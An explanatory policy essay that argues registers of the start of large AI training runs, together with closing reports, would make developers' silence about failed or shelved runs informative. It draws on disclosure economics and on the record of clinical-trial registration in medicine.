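# Mandatory reporting of large AI training runs as a check on selective disclosure

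## What is a training run, and what does selective disclosure hide?

A training run is one continuous effort to fit an AI model to data, and it ends when the developer finishes or stops it. During the run, computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that its output matches the data more closely. A few companies carry out the largest runs, on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and each company decides which results to announce. Selective disclosure means announcing the favourable results and staying silent about the unfavourable ones. As a result, the public record of AI progress includes a larger share of the successes than of the failures.

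Some laws and proposals require a developer to tell a government that it plans or has begun a large training run, whether or not it ever releases a model. These are safety measures, meant to give officials early notice of models that might be dangerous. They might also make the record of failures more complete, because the developer would have to report the run before anyone knew how it would turn out.

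### The life of a large run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified sequence of four stages, though developers' methods differ: design, training, enhancement and deployment. In the design stage, the developer decides the model's number of parameters and amount of training data, and reserves the chips. Mistakes at this stage are expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to estimate accurately how much computation a run will need before they start it, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out.

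Engineers next do trial runs, training much smaller models to test the design. They use the results to predict how the large model will perform. These predictions are based on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the amount of computation and the size of the model's errors.

Then the developer starts the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's "lifecycle" from the first day of this run, which excludes the smaller experiments before it.

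Runs of this size are usually interrupted. Hardware fails, so the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. The plan for *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman's (2026) lecture for Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, allotted half an hour to launching a run and an hour to keeping it running. Any law about stopped runs has to allow for interruptions, because a run that crashes and resumes the next day has not been abandoned. The developer can also test checkpoints during the run, and if the results disappoint, managers can change the settings or pause or stop the run.

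After pre-training, the developer trains the model further through fine-tuning, which uses smaller, selected sets of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Managers can halt this phase too. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had paused some RL training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's largest planned RL runs were still on hold at that point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later said that one large run had restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting. Outsiders know this because OpenAI chose to publish it.

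Once the model is ready, employees may use it inside the company for some time before any customer sees it, and the company may never release it.

A legislature could attach a report to any of several points in this sequence:

| Point in the run | Possible report | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and reservation of chips | Start notice, with the expected size and date | Start-triggered |
| First day of pre-training | Start notice | Start-triggered |
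| Computation passes a set amount | Notice that the run has crossed the threshold | Start-triggered |
| Developer finishes or stops the run | Closing report on how the run ended | Follow-up to a start notice |
| Employees begin to use the model | Report on internal use | Separate from both start and release |
| Model reaches people outside the company | Description of the model and its tests | Release-triggered |

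A duty to report a training run when it starts applies even if the run never produces a model. If the duty arises only when a developer makes a model available to others, a developer that stops a run halfway does not have to report it. A start notice alone is also incomplete, because it records the attempt but not the outcome.

### How to measure the size of a run

A legislature writing such a duty has to define which runs are large. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In an example from Heim and Koessler, a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

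For the usual kind of language model there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the six in the formula. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Passing the error back, to work out how each parameter should change, takes about four more, for a total of about six. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

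Training a model with 10^12 (one trillion) parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens takes about 10^26 operations, which is six times the product of the two numbers.

An engineer can calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. The European Commission uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Epoch AI puts the typical share for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, each chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a cluster of 100,000 chips delivers 4 × 10^19. At that rate, the cluster would pass 10^25 operations before the end of the third day and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

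Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic. At the same price, the cluster in this example would cost about $125 million for about 69 million chip-hours. Salaries and trial runs are extra.

There is less agreement about what to count in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. That was reasonable in 2024, but the case for ignoring later training has weakened now that OpenAI has reinforcement learning runs large enough for it to call them "frontier" runs. The European Commission does count later training, along with the computation a developer uses to generate its own private training data, and it accepts estimates within 30 per cent. It lets developers leave out exploratory research, and failed experiments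 in generating data if they discard the results, so nobody could work out from a finished model's figure how many attempts came before it.

### Why compute became the trigger

Training compute suits a duty that starts with the run mainly because a developer can work it out from the plan and the budget before the model exists. Nobody can test a model's abilities before there is a model, or count its users before release. Heim and Koessler also argue that the figure is easy to calculate, rises with a model's abilities, and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. A cloud provider could confirm it without seeing how the model works, and a high threshold spares small firms, which cannot afford runs of that size. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips draw a great deal of power and are hard to hide, and that only a small number of companies can make the chips.

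Critics object that compute is a poor guide to danger, and Heim and Koessler concede much of this. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it riskier, but each of these relationships is imprecise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state's governor convened, adds that better algorithms soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It also describes a shift of computation from training models to running them, which existing thresholds don't account for, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Like Heim and Koessler, the California report broadly recommends using compute as a first filter and judging the risk by other means.

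The objection has less force when the aim is to count runs. A register of attempts needs a threshold that is clear and applies early, but it need not mark the point at which models become dangerous. A more serious problem is that the threshold becomes outdated. It may at first cover a handful of runs and later cover very many, while techniques that save compute let capable models fall below it.

The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the US state laws that followed use the same number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries the highest risks. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate it takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds. In every case the developer supplies the figure, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance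 of AI Compute* (2026) no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking it.

### Abandoned runs, shelved models and missed targets

An abandoned run is one that the developer stopped before it produced a finished model. OpenAI's Arrakis is an example. Victor and Holmes, in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*, reported that engineers began work in late 2022 on a model that would make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Training started the following spring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled Arrakis, its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, and the team soon saw that performance was too low. It spent a month on adjustments before the leadership cancelled the project. The design had worked in early tests but failed in the larger model, and it was unclear why. Researchers at other companies would have found it useful to know about this failure.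 The project had ended by the middle of 2023, according to Fortune (2023), but the public heard of it only in October, from journalists with unnamed sources.

A shelved model is one that the developer finished training but did not release. The model may be too weak, too expensive to run or too dangerous, or the developer may prefer to keep it for internal use. From outside, a shelved model looks the same as one awaiting launch. GPT-4 was awaiting launch at the end of 2022, as OpenAI had completed it earlier that year and released it in March 2023.

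A run misses its target when the model performs worse than the developer had predicted or required beforehand. OpenAI abandoned Arrakis after it missed its target, but a developer can also release a model that fell short. This may have happened with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* described a model with better language skills that struggled with coding, among other things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, took the modest name GPT-4.5 as a sign that Orion had fallen short of what scaling laws implied (Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*). He may well be right, but a product name is weak evidence. Confirming this would require OpenAI's forecast from before the run, and developers are not obliged to publish such forecasts when they release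 a model.

### Judging progress without the number of attempts

Suppose a developer announces four successful training runs. If it made only four attempts, its success rate is 100 per cent. If it also hid one failure, the rate is 80 per cent, and if it hid four, the rate is 50 per cent. In general, s successes and f hidden failures give a rate of s/(s + f), and outsiders know only s. In 2025 only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). With so few runs, each hidden one makes a large difference to the rate.

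Selective disclosure can lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. People who see only the successes will think that adding compute works more reliably than it does, and may expect the next advance too soon. If a developer shelves a strong model, people who do not know about it will underestimate what developers can already build.

Forecasters also need outcomes that somebody can check. The question "Will any company begin a run above 10^27 operations this year?" has a true answer, but if a company keeps such a run secret, the question may never resolve, or the organisers may resolve it as "no" for lack of evidence and penalise the forecasters who were right.

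In the summer of 2026, outsiders tried to establish whether OpenAI was working on its largest pre-training run so far, codenamed Doug. According to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, their sources were an account on the social network X and a memo from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. The memo described OpenAI as having overcome its problems with pre-training, which implies earlier trouble but doesn't show how many runs failed because of it. SemiAnalysis also believed that OpenAI had built its models up to the GPT-5 series on a foundation from the GPT-4o generation of 2024, but OpenAI never confirmed this. If the firm was right, OpenAI may have tried and failed to replace that foundation, or it may not have tried, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

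## Why would registering the start of a run make silence informative?

A developer can stay silent whether a run failed or never took place, so outsiders were left guessing about OpenAI. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly using sellers and company managers as examples. In their models, people treat silence as bad news only to the extent that they know there is something to disclose. A start notice would give outsiders part of that knowledge by telling them that a run had begun.

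### When everyone knows that a result exists

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether a seller can mislead buyers by saying nothing. In one example, a seller offers a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples, and the buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, the buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, they conclude there are exactly six.

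The same thing happens among AI developers if everyone knows that each of them has a test result. Suppose the results are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). If all the developers stay silent, outsiders rate each of them at the average, 0.5. Those with results above 0.5 do better by publishing, so they publish. The average among the rest is now 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and the process repeats. Economists call this unravelling. In the end, only a developer with the worst possible result has no reason to publish, so outsiders can infer that result from its silence.

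*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. In a second version, the buyer has time for only a few of the items. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown.

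If outsiders know that a developer made six training runs and it describes only four, they can conclude that the other two went no better than the worst of the four. Without knowing there were six, they have no reason to think any are missing. Someone reading a developer's announcements is close to that second position.

Grossman did not think this was an argument for disclosure laws. If sellers cannot lie and disclosure costs nothing, buyers can ask, and a broad legal duty may lead sellers to publish so much that nobody can find the important facts. But he also noted that such a law appears useful when buyers don't know what to ask about. Outsiders who have never heard of a training run are in that position.

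### When there may be nothing to report

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom suggested also studying a buyer who cannot check how much data the salesman has, but did not do so. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the similar problem of managers who are reluctant to publish information such as forecasts of annual earnings. This reluctance is common even when publication would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. If unravelling worked, managers would publish such information, but in Dye's model they don't always do so, because investors are unsure whether they have any, and a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

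To see how much bad news can stay hidden this way, suppose that a developer has a result with probability p and that results are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The developer wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. It can prove any result it has, but it cannot prove that it has none. It therefore publishes results above some cut-off t and withholds those below.

Outsiders who hear nothing have two possibilities to weigh. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and they would keep their initial estimate of 0.5. With probability p × t there is a result below the cut-off, and such results average t/2. Their estimate after silence is the weighted average:

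estimate = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing it and by staying silent, so the estimate must equal t. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Probability p that a result exists | Developer withholds results below | Share of silent developers that have a result |
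|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Approaching 1 | 0 | Approaching 100% |

The middle column also gives outsiders' estimate of a developer that says nothing. At p = 0.5, silence lowers this estimate only from 0.5 to 0.41, because most silent developers have nothing to report. At p = 0.9, silence lowers it to 0.24.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model and described a way to catch managers who have withheld information. Suppose a developer stays silent because its result, 0.35, is below the cut-off of 0.41. Journalists then report that the project went badly, and outsiders lower their estimate to 0.2. The developer now gains by publishing the 0.35, but doing so reveals that it had been withholding a result.

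A register of starts works by raising p. Without one, outsiders must allow for the possibility that the developer never began a run. Once they see a start notice, they are unsure only whether the run has produced a result. A complete register would also help developers that have not run anything. In the example with p = 0.5, outsiders lower their estimate for these developers to 0.41 because they might be hiding something. The register would show that they had no run to hide, and the estimate would return to 0.5.

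The cut-off falls slowly as p rises, though. At p = 0.99 a developer still withholds the worst 9 per cent of its results, and p would have to reach about 0.9999 for it to withhold only the worst 1 per cent. Start notices alone are unlikely to create that much certainty, because a run that has begun may still be going, or may have stopped for lack of chips before anyone could judge the model. A closing report would remove most of this doubt.

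### What a forecaster could infer

Dye's model treats developers as making a calculated choice about each result. A forecaster may prefer to start from rough habits. Suppose that in a given period a lab begins a large run with probability 0.7, and that a run succeeds with probability 0.6. The lab keeps a quarter of its successes quiet, perhaps because it wants the model for internal use, and it never announces a failure. "Failure" here includes both abandoned runs and missed targets. These numbers are only for illustration. In 1,000 such periods the forecaster would expect:

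| What happened | Periods | Periods in which the lab is silent |
|---|---|---|
| No run | 300 | 300 |
| Success, announced | 315 | 0 |
| Success, kept quiet | 105 | 105 |
| Failure | 280 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 685 |

Without a register, the forecaster knows only that the lab has said nothing. The lab is silent in 685 periods and has failed in 280 of them, so the probability of failure is 280/685, or 0.41. If the register shows that a run started, the forecaster can exclude the 300 silent periods without a run, which raises the probability of failure to 280/385, or 0.73.

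Some of that increase comes from the start notice itself. Before the forecaster has waited for an announcement, the probability of a failed run is 0.28 without a register and 0.40 with a start on record. Silence then adds 13 percentage points without a register and 33 with a start on record, because it is much stronger evidence when the forecaster knows there was a run.

The result depends heavily on how many successes the lab keeps quiet:

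- If it announces every success, silence after a recorded start means certain failure.
- If it keeps half of them quiet, the probability of failure is 0.57.
- If it keeps them all quiet, silence adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.40.

No forecaster outside the lab knows what share of its successes it keeps quiet. Start notices would not reveal this, though a few years of closing reports might. A register might also lower the share, because a lab that stayed quiet about a success would know that people now suspected it of failing. If the lab then kept only an eighth of its successes quiet, the probability of failure after silence would rise to 0.84.

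All these figures assume that the run is over and the lab has had time to announce a success. If there is an even chance that the run is still going, the probability that it has already failed is only 0.26. A notice giving the start date and planned training compute would help the forecaster judge how long to wait. Pre-training takes a large cluster about a month, and further training and testing follow, so a lab's silence in the first few months would be little evidence of failure.

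### Can developers prove their results, and at what cost?

Unravelling requires claims that somebody can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which a patient cannot easily verify. In AI, outsiders can repeat many tests on a released model, but they can't test a shelved one unless the developer gives them access. A developer with an excellent shelved model might therefore say nothing about it, expecting that few people would believe the claim, and outsiders couldn't tell that silence from the silence after a failure.

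The argument also assumes that publishing does not lower the developer's payoff, and Grossman says that his conclusion fails without this assumption. Suppose everyone knows that a result exists, but publishing it lowers the developer's payoff by c, measured on the same scale of 0 to 1. A developer whose result t is at the cut-off gets t − c if it publishes and t/2, the average of the withheld results, if it does not. These are equal when t = 2c, so if c is 0.1, developers withhold every result below 0.2, even though p is 1.

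For an AI developer, the main drawback of disclosing a run's results is probably what rivals would learn, even from a failure such as OpenAI's Arrakis. The drawback may be greater for good results, if announcing them points competitors towards a technique they have not tried. This is one reason to expect some successes to go unannounced even with a complete register, and not to treat every recorded start without an announcement as a failure.

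### Do people read silence sceptically?

The models also assume that people draw the right conclusion from silence, but there is experimental evidence that many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

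The participants were playing a simple game, and professional forecasters may do better. But the mistake has a large effect in the models. Suppose everyone knows that a result exists and publishing it is free, but a share n of the audience treats silence as no news and keeps its estimate at 0.5. The rest are fully sceptical, and the developer cares about the average opinion. The developer then withholds any result below a cut-off of n/(1 + n). If half the audience is naive, it withholds the worst third of its results, about as many as if the whole audience were sceptical but the result had only a 75 per cent chance of existing.

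The finding about feedback poses a problem for AI because forecasters would have little chance to learn how sceptical to be. A receiver in a laboratory can play many rounds and see what the sender was hiding. Frontier runs are few, and when a developer says nothing about one, outsiders may not find out for years how it ended, if ever. Closing reports could provide that feedback, even if the developer published them after a long delay.

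### How a register changes what companies try

So far the number of runs has been fixed. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) lets it vary by modelling a drug company that decides whether to pay for a clinical trial. The model is mainly meant for drugs already on the market. The trial shows that the drug is as good as its competitor, shows that it is worse, or is inconclusive. The company can hide a bad result but cannot forge a good one, and it earns more when doctors think better of the drug.

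Voluntary registers fail in this model because companies gain nothing by registering and so don't register. A company that registers a trial and then reports nothing arouses suspicion, while doctors assume that a company that never registered has run no trial. This is a strong reason to make start notices compulsory.

A compulsory register makes every clinical trial visible, but companies still report selectively, because doctors can't tell whether an unreported result was bad or inconclusive. Dahm and colleagues find that adding a database where companies may post results leads to full disclosure. Companies with inconclusive trials use it to prove that they were inconclusive, so doctors know that any company that posts nothing has a bad result. A closing report could serve the same purpose for AI training runs. A developer that stopped a run because of a hardware fault would want to say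 so, and developers that gave no explanation would look worse. But Dahm and colleagues find that the database adds nothing to the register if companies can pass off bad results as inconclusive.

All this makes trials less attractive to the company. Suppose there is an even chance that the drug is as good as its competitor, and that the trial settles the question 80 per cent of the time. Let the company's profit be $100 million multiplied by the square of the probability that doctors give to the drug being good. The model then gives these limits on what the company will pay for the trial:

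| Rule | Most the company will pay | What sceptical doctors learn |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $30 million, or $39 million if doctors expect a trial | Good results |
| Compulsory register | $17 million | Which trials took place, and good results |
| Compulsory register and voluntary results database | $20 million | Which trials took place, and all results |
| Voluntary results database only | $30 million, or $45 million if doctors expect a trial | All results, if they expect a trial |

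The register lowers the limit because it lets a company prove that it has not run a trial. A company that skips the trial can then avoid the suspicion of hiding a bad result that it might otherwise face, so running one becomes a gamble that can lower the drug's reputation as well as raise it. If profit rose only in proportion to reputation, the possible gains and losses would cancel out, and no company would pay anything for a registered trial. Dahm and colleagues think that profits in the drug industry rise steeply enough with reputation for companies to still pay for trials, since the top tenth of new drugs accounted for about half of the total value.

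The last row of the table is the best outcome only if doctors can predict when a company will run a trial and treat a missing result as a bad one. Doctors then get all the results, and companies have the strongest incentive to run trials. With naive doctors, the database alone changes nothing. A register still helps them, because in the model even a naive doctor becomes suspicious when a registered trial has no result. The experiments suggest that this may be optimistic, but the benefit to naive observers is the better argument for a register of training runs, since few members of the public could guess when a developer was likely to begin a run.

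The lost trials are mostly those that would have taught doctors least. In the same example, if doctors already think a drug is 90 per cent likely to be good, the company would run a $10 million trial of it without any rules, but not with a register and a database. With both in place, it would still run the trial for a drug that doctors think has even odds of being good. Dahm and colleagues expect the strongest effect on "seeding trials", which companies design more to influence what doctors prescribe than to learn anything.

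The deterrent effect is probably weaker for AI. In this model, a trial is valuable to the company only because it changes what doctors believe, whereas a training run also produces an AI system that the developer wants to sell or use. A developer that expected large revenue from a new system would not give up the run just because a failure might become known. The effect might be larger for a smaller company that needed to impress investors and would be badly hurt by a visible failure.

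Dahm and colleagues add that a register has no effect if decision-makers cannot see it or if its entries are uninformative. A start notice that only a regulator can read raises p for the regulator and leaves everyone else's estimate unchanged. Developers also have to comply. If one start in ten went unreported, a forecaster who had seen neither an entry nor an announcement from the lab in the earlier example would still have to allow an 8 per cent chance that it had run and failed. In 2009, Dahm and colleagues cited evidence of poor compliance with trial registers.

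## Has compulsory registration reduced selective reporting in medicine?

Medicine has the longest record of making researchers register studies before anyone knows the results. The best evidence on whether reporting has improved concerns antidepressants, and journals have given a more honest picture of new ones since registration became compulsory. Several other things changed over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from registration. Many sponsors (the companies, universities and other bodies responsible for trials) still fail to report results.

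### How registration became compulsory

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, often by comparing it with a dummy treatment, or placebo. Sponsors used to be free to leave unwelcome results unpublished. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that in 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children. The United States already had a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, created under a 1997 act, but registration was largely voluntary.

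In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it publicly by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register.

The editors do not require sponsors to report results, and their only sanction is refusal to publish, according to the University at Buffalo's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting Requirements Summary Table* (2024). The rule still gave sponsors a reason to register every trial, because they cannot know at the start whether a trial will succeed, and without registration they lose the chance to publish a success in a leading journal. In the model of Dahm and colleagues, companies ignore a purely voluntary register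 because it offers no such reward.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added legal duties, which the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), enforces. For a trial covered by the act, the procedure is now as follows:

1. The sponsor registers the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, according to NLM, the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry. The entry names the primary outcome, the main measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment.
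2. The sponsor submits results to the registry within a year of the "primary completion date", when the last participant makes the final visit at which researchers measure the primary outcome.
3. If the sponsor misses the deadline, the FDA can send a preliminary warning and then a formal notice of noncompliance.
4. If the sponsor does not correct the violation within 30 days of the formal notice, the FDA can impose a fine.

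For years people disagreed about which trials the act covered. The government settled this with a rule published in 2016 that took effect in 2017. Fines can exceed $10,000 a day, and the government can also withhold federal grants, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

The duty has large gaps. It leaves out observational studies and phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the act does not apply to most of them. Sponsors may also postpone reporting if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

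### What journals left out about antidepressants

Measuring selective reporting requires a list of all the trials, including the unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for any drug it approves, because a company seeking approval must submit the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. In 2008 Turner and colleagues used these records to compare the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published.

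According to the summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the 51 published trials appeared successful, while the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

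Some of the trials described as unpublished did appear in print. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found that only nine were missing from the literature altogether. Another 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials. Most of these articles did not address whether the drug had worked better than a placebo, so a reader could find a trial in print without learning that it had failed.

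In the follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They counted a trial as transparently published if the article agreed with the FDA's verdict.

| | 74 older trials | 30 newer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trials published transparently | 11% | 47% (7 of 15) |
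| Exaggeration of the drugs' effect in journals | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The second row gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the effect in journals and the effect in the FDA's files. For the newer drugs, the effect was 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so published articles still overstated it by about a fifth.

This is an improvement, but the numbers are small, and the newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones. Turner and colleagues give public registry numbers for 22 of the 30 newer trials, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. The five trials they mark as "not published", all of the drug vilazodone, have no registry number. We would expect this pattern if registration made trials harder to leave unpublished, but the five may just be older, from a time when few companies registered their trials.

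Some registered trials were still misreported. Journal articles on two registered trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, reported statistically significant benefits where the FDA had found none.

### Choosing the outcome after seeing the results

Researchers can mislead without hiding a trial if they measure many outcomes and then emphasise whichever came out best. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test it on ten unrelated outcomes with the usual threshold for significance, which gives each a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22 per cent. With 20 outcomes it is 40 per cent. Naming the primary outcome in advance prevents this, as long as somebody checks the published results against it.

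Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for an effect of registration in 55 large heart trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government research body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did. All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

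Unpublished trials are unlikely to explain this, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin point instead to researchers' freedom to choose outcomes. Seven of the earlier articles did not identify a primary outcome, while all the later ones did. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, the share of trials reported as successes might have been about the same as before 2000.

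Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. They found no shift in placebo use that could explain it, but ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The NHLBI had also become more involved in designing and running the trials.

The dates also call for caution, because the comparison splits trials at publication in 2000, five years before the editors' rule took effect and seven before the statute. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 act, so they cannot have registered at the outset. At best, the comparison shows the effect of declaring an outcome before publication, perhaps years into a trial. That is suggestive evidence for fixing targets early, but only weak support for start notices.

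*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* provides more direct evidence of outcome switching. It follows 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 in the 2008 study. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and journals published 25 of these. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the article omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome for a secondary one. Another five had abstracts that concluded that the drug worked. Only 10 of the 52 were therefore published without either problem.

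The sample includes trials from before and after 2005, so it doesn't give a rate of outcome switching among registered trials. The researchers could detect switches only because the FDA's files recorded what each trial was originally meant to measure.

### Do sponsors file their results?

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first study of compliance with the new rule. It applied the rule's criteria to every entry in the registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of these (41 per cent), and on time or late for 2,686 (64 per cent). The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

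Companies reported results on time more often than universities, and sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. The US government did worst, reporting 31 per cent of the trials it sponsored on time. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, and found no public record of any enforcement.

Reporting has probably improved since 2019, but it is still poor. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6 per cent of the trials that are very likely to fall under the duty have no results in the registry. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5 per cent for the missing share.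 TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial results, blames the difference on a badly written law, because FDA staff have to search each trial's files to work out whether it is covered. The missing share was 36 per cent in 2019, but the methods differ and sponsors of older trials have had longer to catch up.

The FDA has rarely used its enforcement powers. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists eight formal notices, the earliest from April 2021, more than 13 years after the statute, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent in October 2026. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to impose penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

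Europe has similar problems under a newer law, in force since 2022, which also gives sponsors 12 months to report. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner describes a check of the first 234 drug trials due to report. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. The researchers also found 47 supposed results documents that lacked a primary outcome, the number of participants or both. Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED and led the study, says that regulators never looked inside the files.

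Sponsors can also avoid the deadline by never declaring a trial finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work showing that some researchers left completed trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing the results. Registration is also often late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that, of 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017, researchers had registered only 64 per cent in advance.

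### Four elements of a useful register

Medicine's experience suggests that four elements matter, and each has a possible counterpart in AI.

| Element | In US medicine | For a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Start notice | Registration within 21 days of the first enrolment | Notice that a run is planned or has begun, with its date and planned training compute |
| Target fixed in advance | The primary outcome | Predicted or required scores on named tests |
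| Closing report | Results within a year of primary completion | How the run ended, including any early stop, and the scores it reached |
| Public access with enforcement | An open registry, and fines that the FDA has yet to impose | Entries that outsiders can read, perhaps after a delay, and penalties that a regulator uses |

The elements depend on one another. A start notice needs a closing report, and if the sponsor hasn't set a target in advance, it can pick the most flattering measure for that report.

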